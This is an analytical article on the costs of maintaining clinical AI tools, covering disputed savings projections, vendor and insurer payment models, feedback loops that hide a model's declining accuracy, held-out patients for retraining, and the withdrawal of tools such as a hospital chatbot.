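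Research on the economics of AI in health care has grown since 2020, when *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* found only six studies worth assessing in detail. None of them contained a complete cost-benefit analysis.

### A projected saving of $31 million

A cost-benefit analysis can include upkeep and still be unreliable. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*, Keller, Schuessler and colleagues (2025) modelled a program to predict which cancer patients will need emergency or unplanned hospital care within 180 days of starting drug treatment. They assumed it would cost $1 million in the first year and $200,000 a year to maintain after that. Part-time work by a nurse and an advanced practice provider (a clinician such as a nurse practitioner) would add $112,765 a year. Nobody had deployed the program, so the savings of $31.11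 million over six years were also a projection.

That total appears to contain an arithmetic error. With the published assumptions, the program prevents about 119 cases a year at $17,032 each. After costs, this saves about $0.91 million in the first year and $1.71 million in each later year, so the running total grows like this:

| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
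| Total saved so far ($ million) | 0.91 | 2.62 | 4.33 | 6.04 | 7.75 | 9.46 |

The saving over six years is therefore $9.46 million. Adding the six running totals together gives exactly $31.11 million, but that counts the first year's saving six times. The article's estimate of 2,499 fewer patients needing acute care has the same problem, since 119 fewer patients a year for six years is 714.

Even the six-year saving of $9.46 million may be too high. The calculation counts the full $17,032 as saved for each prevented case, although patients who never needed acute care still cost $9,591 on average. Counting only the difference reduces the six-year saving to about $2.6 million, with a loss in the first year. The true saving could be higher than $2.6 million, because the researchers left out hospitals' facility fees, which can be a large part of the bill for an admission.

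The projection also assumes that 35% of cases are preventable and that staff prevent every preventable case the program flags. At the reported accuracy, the program would flag about 340 patients a year who go on to need acute care and about 870 who don't. Staff would have the equivalent of three-quarters of a full-time post to deal with all of them. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, the program broke even within six years only if staff prevented more than 27% of cases.

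### Evidence of real savings

Some savings are much better established. In the MASAI trial, for example, reading workload fell by 44%, or around 46,000 readings. If each reading took a minute, radiologists saved nearly 800 hours, which would leave plenty of time for monitoring.

Checking doesn't always use up the time saved, either. Wang and Wang cite a 12-month controlled study in German eye care, in which doctors who used a documentation assistant documented more efficiently and the amount of revision by senior doctors did not increase significantly compared with the control group.

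But such savings have been hard to find in hospitals' total spending. *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings* (2026), a study of the British and Australian health systems, calls large, measurable savings "elusive" and cites evidence that 50% to 57% of health care AI deployments fail to demonstrate their projected results. Some of those deployments may still have saved money, since a hospital that never measured its costs beforehand can't demonstrate a saving. Even so, hospitals shouldn't count on projected savings to pay for upkeep.

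### Who does the work

People may agree that a model needs maintenance but each think it is someone else's job. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, ten of them specialists in clinical computing. A computer scientist said it probably wasn't a machine learning researcher's role to make sure that deployment goes well, but doubted that hospital IT teams could do it, because old software already overwhelms them. Another interviewee said that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on" to recalibrate models.

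That leaves clinicians, who already see the tool's output every day. One legal expert compared this arrangement to sending off a whole football team except the goalkeeper. Clinicians see only one patient at a time, which makes a pattern of errors hard to notice, as in the earlier sepsis example.

Staff turnover adds to the cost. One interviewee said their academic centre couldn't afford experienced engineers, so it hired junior ones, trained them, and then lost them to better-paid jobs. Each time an engineer leaves, the hospital pays to train a replacement and loses whatever the engineer knew about the model but never wrote down.

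Owens and colleagues argue that some of the neglect is "strategic ignorance", meaning hospitals benefit from not knowing about failures they could be liable for. The interviews are good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of this motive. Interviewees mostly described people who knew about the problems but were afraid of being "left behind" if they slowed down. A lack of money and staff would lead to much the same neglect. No interviewee was listed as working in hospital IT or finance, so the people whom others described as too busy had little chance to explain what they would need.

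The simplest remedy is to assign the work before the tool goes live. Callahan and colleagues describe how Stanford makes one person responsible for the tool's budget, another for its clinical use and another for its computing. One expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed suggested copying American rules for hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director responsible for checking tests locally, even those the FDA has approved. This would put someone in charge of the work, but the hospital would still have to pay the director.

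Hospitals need a list of their AI tools to work out what upkeep will cost, and many would first have to compile one. According to *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a 2025 survey found that 84% of American health systems had some form of AI committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. Some of the others may keep a list by hand.

### What vendors charge for

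A vendor can take over some of this work, but the price and the contract determine how much. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, divide pricing into two main types. (Shah is a co-author, and another co-author works for the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners.) In usage-based pricing, the hospital pays for each user or each use, and neither side earns more by keeping the tool accurate. The vendor earns more when clinicians use the tool more, and the hospital may restrict use to save money, whether or not that use helps patients.

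*Performance-based* pricing ties payment to a measurable result. For example, a hospital might pay a basic fee for a program that predicts worsening heart failure, plus a share of the money it saves from fewer readmissions. This gives the vendor a reason to maintain the program, but only as far as it affects the chosen result. If the vendor instead receives a share of extra billing revenue, it earns more when the software suggests codes for a more serious illness than the patient has. Jain and colleagues describe this problem, called *upcoding*, in tools used by private Medicare plans.

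A cheaper product can also shift work to clinicians. Wang and Wang cite an English evaluation of software that drafts notes from consultations. Standalone products were easier to start using than those built into the health record, but clinicians had to copy the text across by hand. If that takes 20 seconds per visit, clinicians at a clinic with 50,000 visits a year spend about 278 hours copying text, and that time may be worth more than the difference in price.

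Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask who will test the tool on its own patients, who will pay to repeat the test after a new version, how quickly the vendor must respond to a fault, and whether the hospital can get the logs it needs for monitoring. It should also agree on terms for ending the contract, because the market for some of these products is changing quickly and the vendor may not last as long as the hospital needs the tool.

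### What insurers pay for

American insurers pay separately for only a few AI tools. One is automated screening for diabetic eye disease, which has its own billing code. Private insurers pay about 2.8 times as much for it as government programmes do, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite. The same research, published in 2023, found that only two AI devices had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years, although the FDA had cleared more than 500.

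A fee per examination pays for upkeep only indirectly. A clinic that screens 200 patients a year earns a fiftieth as much from these fees as one that screens 10,000, but it needs at least as many confirmed cases to revalidate the tool. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also makes extra payments for some new technologies in hospitals. These payments usually last no more than three years, but monitoring must continue for as long as the tool is in use.

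Most other tools have to compete for the hospital's general technology budget. A licence for note-drafting software, for instance, brings in no payment of its own. The hospital can try to recover the cost by having doctors see more patients, billing more completely, or losing fewer doctors to burnout. Patients sometimes pay directly, as when some American clinics charge extra for an AI reading of a mammogram.

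These payment rules influence which tools hospitals adopt. Of the first six proposals that Stanford assessed, Callahan and colleagues projected that three would support themselves financially:

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Financial projection |
|---|---|---|
| Better documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Supports itself |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries | About 5,800 | Supports itself |
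| Finding narrowed arteries in the legs | About 1,400 | Supports itself |
| Detecting sepsis caught in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside money |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside money |
| Spotting heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside money |

Stanford doesn't require a tool to pay for itself, but the two that had moved towards deployment, one for documentation and one for leg arteries, both did. Six proposals are too few to establish a pattern, and leaders also considered how many patients each tool would help. Even so, it is worrying that the tools for sepsis and heart attacks were among those that needed outside money.

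The leg-artery program shows how payment can weaken the reason to repair a model. The assessment projected that a significant part of the program's financial margin would come from testing patients it had wrongly flagged. If the program began to raise more false alarms, the hospital could earn more, at least until its staff ran out of time for the tests.

Stanford's assessment of the cancer program found that avoiding emergency visits would need outside money, largely because the proposal included hiring full-time nurses. Keller and colleagues, also at Stanford, projected large savings from a similar idea, but they assumed less staff time and calculated the savings from Medicare's point of view. When a hospital prevents an admission, Medicare saves the payment, while the hospital pays for the program and may lose the income. An organisation that both runs hospitals and pays for their care,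 such as the Veterans Health Administration, has a stronger reason to invest because it receives more of the savings.

### Small hospitals and shared services

Many upkeep costs barely depend on how many patients a hospital treats. If the hypothetical imaging program made 5,000 recommendations a year instead of 50,000, hosting and checking would cost a tenth as much, but the other costs in the table would stay the same. The five-year total would fall by only a third, to about $765,000. Each recommendation would cost about $31, compared with less than $5 at the larger hospital. A licence priced by use would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

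A model developed elsewhere may also fit worst at small hospitals. A legal expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues imagined a model from a large academic centre running at a community hospital in southern Idaho: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice."

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reported in January 2025. That seems too strong, given the checks Mayo Clinic and Stanford run, but those are two of the richest hospital systems in the country.

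Hospitals could reduce these costs by sharing the work. If ten small hospitals used the same program and split the cost of monitoring, revalidation and updating equally, each would save about $206,000 over five years, or 27% of its total. In practice the saving would be smaller, because each hospital would still need some checks on its own patients and equipment. Under the Duke estimate, if half of the $217,138 paid for work that only one hospital system needed to do, and every system repeated the rest, the national total would be about $19.5 million instead of $38.8 million.

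Jain and colleagues propose a national network of *assurance laboratories* to test tools on behalf of many hospitals, followed by shared software that hospitals could use to run the tests themselves. Epic has already released some software of this kind, with code from two academic groups. A laboratory could test a program on a wide range of patients before anyone buys it, but it couldn't detect problems that arise later at a particular hospital, such as a scanner that starts sending the wrong images.

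A regional service that continuously monitors the hospitals' data could catch that kind of fault, but somebody would have to fund it every year. Hospitals could pay by size, so that large ones subsidise small ones, or insurers could contribute because they receive some of the savings. Wang and Wang warn that sharing can move the work to a regional team whose capacity nobody has measured.

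## How reliance and upkeep affect each other

A hospital that skimps on upkeep depends on its clinicians to catch the AI tool's errors. But clinicians' reliance on the tool can hide its loss of accuracy, distort the records the hospital needs to repair it, and make it harder to withdraw. None of the studies described here, however, followed a tool that lost accuracy while its users lost skill. The evidence on distorted records comes mostly from simulations, and only a few hospitals have documented what happened when they withdrew a tool.

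### Choosing what to compare a failing tool with

In the earlier dermatology example, a program that was right about 90% of moles raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 80% to 90%. Suppose the program's accuracy falls to 60% over five years, while the dermatologists respond to right and wrong advice as before. The same formula now gives

assisted accuracy = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.75

The dermatologists misjudge 250 of every 1,000 moles, 50 more than before they had the program. Suppose also that their unaided accuracy has slipped from 80% to 74%. If the hospital tests them now, they will be right 75% of the time with the program and 74% without it, so the program will still look slightly useful.

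| Today's 75% compared with | Accuracy | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The dermatologists with the program, at launch | 90% | The program needs repair |
| The dermatologists without it, before launch | 80% | Diagnosis is worse than before the hospital had the program |
| The dermatologists without it, today | 74% | Switching it off tomorrow would add a few errors |

All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things, and a hospital that makes only the last one could keep a harmful program for years. The break-even point, the program accuracy below which it makes the dermatologists less accurate, was 70% when their unaided accuracy was 80%. It falls to 58% when their unaided accuracy is 74%. If the program's accuracy drops by half a percentage point a month, it reaches 70% after 40 months and 58% after 64, so that hospital would take two more years to see a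 problem.

The one-point advantage could also disappear. Dermatologists who have lost skill will probably catch fewer of the program's errors. If they were right about 40% of the moles it gets wrong, instead of 45%, their assisted accuracy would be 73%, and the program would no longer look useful. But if they have only become less careful, their unaided accuracy might recover soon after the hospital switches the program off. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues also did not establish whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort.

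A hospital can avoid some of this confusion by measuring its dermatologists' unaided accuracy before the program launches. Patients and equipment may also have changed in five years, so the ideal comparison is with similar dermatologists who have never used the program.

Guan and colleagues warn that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring, though they did not measure this. The warning is plausible because a dermatologist who sees 20 moles a week would get less than one more wrong suggestion each month than the month before. The clinicians in earlier examples mostly noticed faults that interrupted their work, such as a missing result or a flood of alerts.

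### When the AI's answer becomes the recorded truth

Checking the program against patients' true diagnoses would reveal the decline. But dermatologists don't send every harmless-looking mole to a laboratory, so for many patients the only recorded diagnosis is the one the dermatologist made after seeing the program's answer.

If the hospital scores the program against these diagnoses, the program's errors count as successes whenever the dermatologists accept them, as with the radiologists' reports earlier. The table shows how accurate the program would appear if no laboratory results were available. The "deferential" dermatologists are the ones from the earlier example, who are right 99% of the time when the program is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

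| Program's true accuracy | Apparent accuracy, original dermatologists | Apparent accuracy, deferential dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 97% |
| 60% | 79% | 91% |

When dermatologists defer to the program, a 30-point fall in its accuracy looks like a 6-point fall. A program that is wrong about four moles in ten then appears as accurate as the good program did with the original dermatologists. Laboratory results would correct some of this distortion, but mainly for moles that somebody found suspicious.

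If the hospital retrains the program on these records, the new version will learn some of the old version's mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take care to prevent it.

Generated text can enter training data in a similar way. An LLM drafts a note, the doctor signs it, and a developer later trains another model on it. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes experiments that repeatedly trained generative medical models on their own output. The models came to represent less of the variety of real disease and became less reliable for diagnosis. The article recommends recording where data came from and keeping authentic clinical data for retraining. Real records will probably degrade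 more slowly than the data in these experiments, because clinicians correct many drafts and write other notes themselves. The Taiwanese nurses, for instance, changed more than half of their drafts.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Records can also mislead when clinicians use a tool well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A sepsis alert is supposed to do this, because the doctor who responds to it tries to prevent the predicted sepsis. If the treatment works, the record can make the alert look like a false alarm.

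Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk of a serious event is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. An accurate risk score shows 50%, so doctors treat such patients, and only 10% of them have the event. If the developer then retrains the score on these results, it will show 10%. Doctors who trust it will stop treating similar patients, whose risk returns to 50%.

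If doctors instead give more treatment to patients with higher scores, the score might settle at 30%. Patients would then get moderate treatment, and 30% would have the event. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, meaning that the predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. The score would be perfectly calibrated, but patients would have three times the risk they would have with full treatment.

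*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how acting on a model's warnings can make a useful model look inaccurate. For example, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours, and the staff prevent it with fluids and a steroid. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model seems, so a hospital might abandon a useful model. The paper recommends measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and fewer patients than predicted become ill, the model may be working.

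A harmful model can look good for the opposite reason. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors offer a machine that adds oxygen to the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model gives such patients no chance. The machine may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would never find out. Both examples are illustrations, and Balcarcel and colleagues did not observe either loop in a hospital.

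### Simulations of retraining

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate the size of the problem. It describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In the first scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten equal periods and trained a model to predict death. To simulate doctors using the model in the next period, they changed the record from "died" to "survived" for a chosen share of the deaths it correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

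In the mildest version, doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths. After one retraining, the AUC of a model for the Boston patients fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to find 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so the model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Most of the decline occurred in the first one or two rounds of retraining.

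The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that the model "lost 9% to 39% specificity". These appear to be relative losses, since a fall from 44% to 27% is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original figure.

Using one model can damage the data for a model built later. In the second scenario, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the hospital later built one to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so the records contained more survivors whose early test results looked dangerous. The later model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, although its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst.

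In the third scenario, doctors used both models at once, and each model reduced the other's "effective accuracy" by 1% to 28%. This figure needs more caution because the researchers assumed that a patient's condition changed whenever doctors acted on one model's prediction. They then counted the other model's earlier prediction as invalid, even if it would have turned out to be right. A real system could also recalculate the prediction from the patient's latest results.

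The simulated losses from retraining in the first scenario may also be too large. In the simulation, 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive instead died of neglect because of their low-risk rating. These patients look low-risk in the data, so a retrained model may have to flag many more patients to keep finding 90% of deaths.

A later study of a real tool suggests a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

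The researchers then simulated retraining. In the simulation closest to what they had observed in real clinicians, clinicians prevented about 10% of the events that CHARTwatch correctly predicted, twice the rate in Vaid's mildest simulation. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the simulated losses added up over time.

### Cleaning the data

The simplest remedy is to record who received a prediction and whether anyone acted on it. Vaid and colleagues tested two ways of using this information: giving it to the retrained model, and excluding patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity.

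Colacci and colleagues tried removing from the training data every patient who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, because the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They found that this may help, but it can also bias the retrained model. In the sepsis example at the start, 60 of the 150 patients with alerts developed sepsis. Removing the other 90 would leave only those who became ill, and the model could learn that everyone with a high score develops sepsis.

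A more ambitious approach is to predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment, such as 50% without a drug and 10% with it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this in principle, because the prediction then includes the treatment's effect. But the approach ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume they know all the important reasons why some patients got the drug and others didn't.

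### Held-out patients

The alternative is to keep a *held-out* group of patients whose clinicians don't see the score. These patients can have all the usual treatments, and the developer retrains the model only on their results. However, they may miss a treatment that the score would have prompted.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated this harm for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the held-out group was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300. By a rough calculation from the published rates, holding out the smaller group would cause 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia, compared with a total of about 8,200. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data.

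They argue that holding no one out can be worse, because a biased score harms patients across the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total cost of holding patients out grows with the population to the power of 2/3, while the cost of a score that stays biased grows in direct proportion to the population. If the population is eight times as large, holding patients out costs four times as much and leaving the score biased costs eight times as much.

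This argument is much weaker for a small hospital. Under one of the paper's simpler assumptions, the best size for the held-out group grows with the square root of the population. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies over five years, a hundredth as many, would need to hold out a tenth as many women, which is about 1,030, or a quarter of its patients.

Whether it is ethical to withhold a risk score from a held-out group of patients depends on what the score predicts. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare a Scottish score for the risk of an emergency admission within a year with the Epic sepsis model. They think withholding the Scottish score could be defensible, because a GP has many other ways to assess a patient and any harm is likely to be small and slow. They consider withholding the sepsis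 score a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because a patient could die within hours of a missed alert.

Clinicians' responses probably distort the data most where withholding a score is most dangerous. But the objection to withholding sepsis alerts from a held-out group assumes that the alerts help. Chislett and colleagues allow for real doubt about a score's benefit only when it is first introduced, until somebody has established whether it works. A hospital may, however, use a score for years without finding out whether it works. If nobody knows whether a sepsis alert saves lives, withholding it at random is an ordinary clinical trial, which might be easier to justify than giving the alert to everyone indefinitely.

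Consent is difficult in either case. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but withholds information that patients might reasonably expect their doctor to have. Choosing whole hospitals at random at least ensures that all patients in a hospital get the same care.

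A hospital that has never had the tool also provides a comparison with doctors whose skills the tool hasn't affected. If a doctor uses the tool for most patients and works without it for a few, her results on those few measure only how well she does unaided today, which is the 74% in the dermatology example.

### Independent labels

Held-out patients solve the problem of prevented outcomes. To address copied diagnoses, a hospital can have specialists label a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. If two specialists spend three minutes each on 500 cases, the work takes 50 hours, or $7,500 at the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier cost table. This cost belongs under revalidation in the lifetime-cost equation.

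The specialists also need to have kept their unaided skill. If using the tool has made them less accurate, their labels will contain more errors, and the hospital will have a poorer standard for judging the model. Laboratory results avoid this problem where they exist.

Developers are under pressure to use cheaper labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines systems in which one AI model evaluates another's output and those evaluations become training data. It proposes recording the source of every label and auditing random cases, including those labelled by AI. If clinicians check only the cases in which the AI has low confidence, they will miss its high-confidence mistakes.

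The article found no prospective study that isolated the effect of using AI labels instead of clinicians' labels and measured it independently of the AI judge. It suggests training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and deciding in advance how much worse the model trained on AI labels can perform and still be acceptable. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this, but it can ask the vendor where the labels came from.

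### Taking a tool away

A hospital may have to remove a tool because it has become inaccurate, the money has run out or the vendor has closed. In the dermatology example, if the hospital lost the program while it was still 90% accurate, dermatologists who had kept their skill would make 100 more errors per 1,000 moles than before, while those whose unaided accuracy had slipped to 74% would make 160 more.

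A service can also become dependent on AI through its staffing. In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a screening service cut its staff to match and then lost the software, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 79% more readings to return to the old system, however skilled they were.

There is little evidence from actual withdrawals of clinical AI. In *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a multi-site English NHS trust two months after it removed a tool that prioritised chest X-rays. Only 40 of 187 people (21.4%) replied, and only five of them were reporting staff, who interpret the X-rays. Two of the five were disappointed by the withdrawal, and one had grown reliant on the tool.

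Of all respondents, 70% thought the AI had benefited patients, about the same as in earlier surveys. After the withdrawal, 35% reported a logistical burden, compared with 26% late in the tool's use and 52% soon after its introduction. With so few replies, the rise from 26% to 35% could easily be due to chance. In written comments, some staff regretted losing a faster or clinically useful service, while others were relieved. Some described the emotional strain of dealing with patients whose care the AI had escalated.

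The survey documents one person's reliance, but it didn't test whether anyone read X-rays less accurately or more slowly without the tool. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did measure performance after the software was taken away, and its experienced doctors did about as well as before they had it.

Packer and colleagues propose assessing the effects of withdrawing a tool beforehand, removing it gradually, and supporting staff afterwards. Gradual removal would give clinicians time to practise without the tool, but it isn't possible if a vendor suddenly closes or the tool has become dangerous. From the day they start using a tool, hospitals therefore need a plan for working without it. Wang and Wang suggest that the plan include a budget for the transition and agreed formats for exporting data from the system.

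Temporary failures also provide some evidence. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions one pause in sepsis alerts, probably at the University of Michigan, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but doesn't report how patients fared without them. When the Mayo Clinic program that outlined arteries failed, specialists could still do the job, but each outline took them 25 minutes longer.

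### A chatbot that few people missed

An AI tool can also be easy to withdraw. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) followed a chatbot at a government hospital in Southeast Asia with about 2,000 beds. Staff used it on their phones to look up duty rosters, drug information and hospital guidelines, not to diagnose patients. In a pilot in the emergency department, it cut the time to find roster information from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds.

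The hospital launched the chatbot more widely in December 2023, with 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. Senior doctors got many of the first licences but hardly needed them, because they could look things up on their office computers. The project team then gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, who were more often on the move, and queries rose fourfold.

Keeping the chatbot's information up to date then became the problem. Each department had to supply and update its own information, which was extra work with no obvious benefit to the people doing it. The agency that ran the hospital's IT systems also had to approve every upload, and it couldn't keep up. Around July 2024, the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that couldn't connect to the chatbot. Users looked up rosters more than anything else, so many of them switched to the app.

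When the hospital reviewed the chatbot after a year, it was paying for licences, secure hosting and support for a tool that few people used and that other systems could partly replace. It closed the chatbot on 28 February 2025 and moved the remaining users to those systems.

In this case, poor upkeep reduced reliance, and low use then removed the reason to pay for upkeep. The staff could see the decline because anyone who rings the wrong doctor from an old roster finds out immediately. But a clinician who accepts a wrong risk score may never find out, so a diagnostic tool could stay in use long after its accuracy has fallen.
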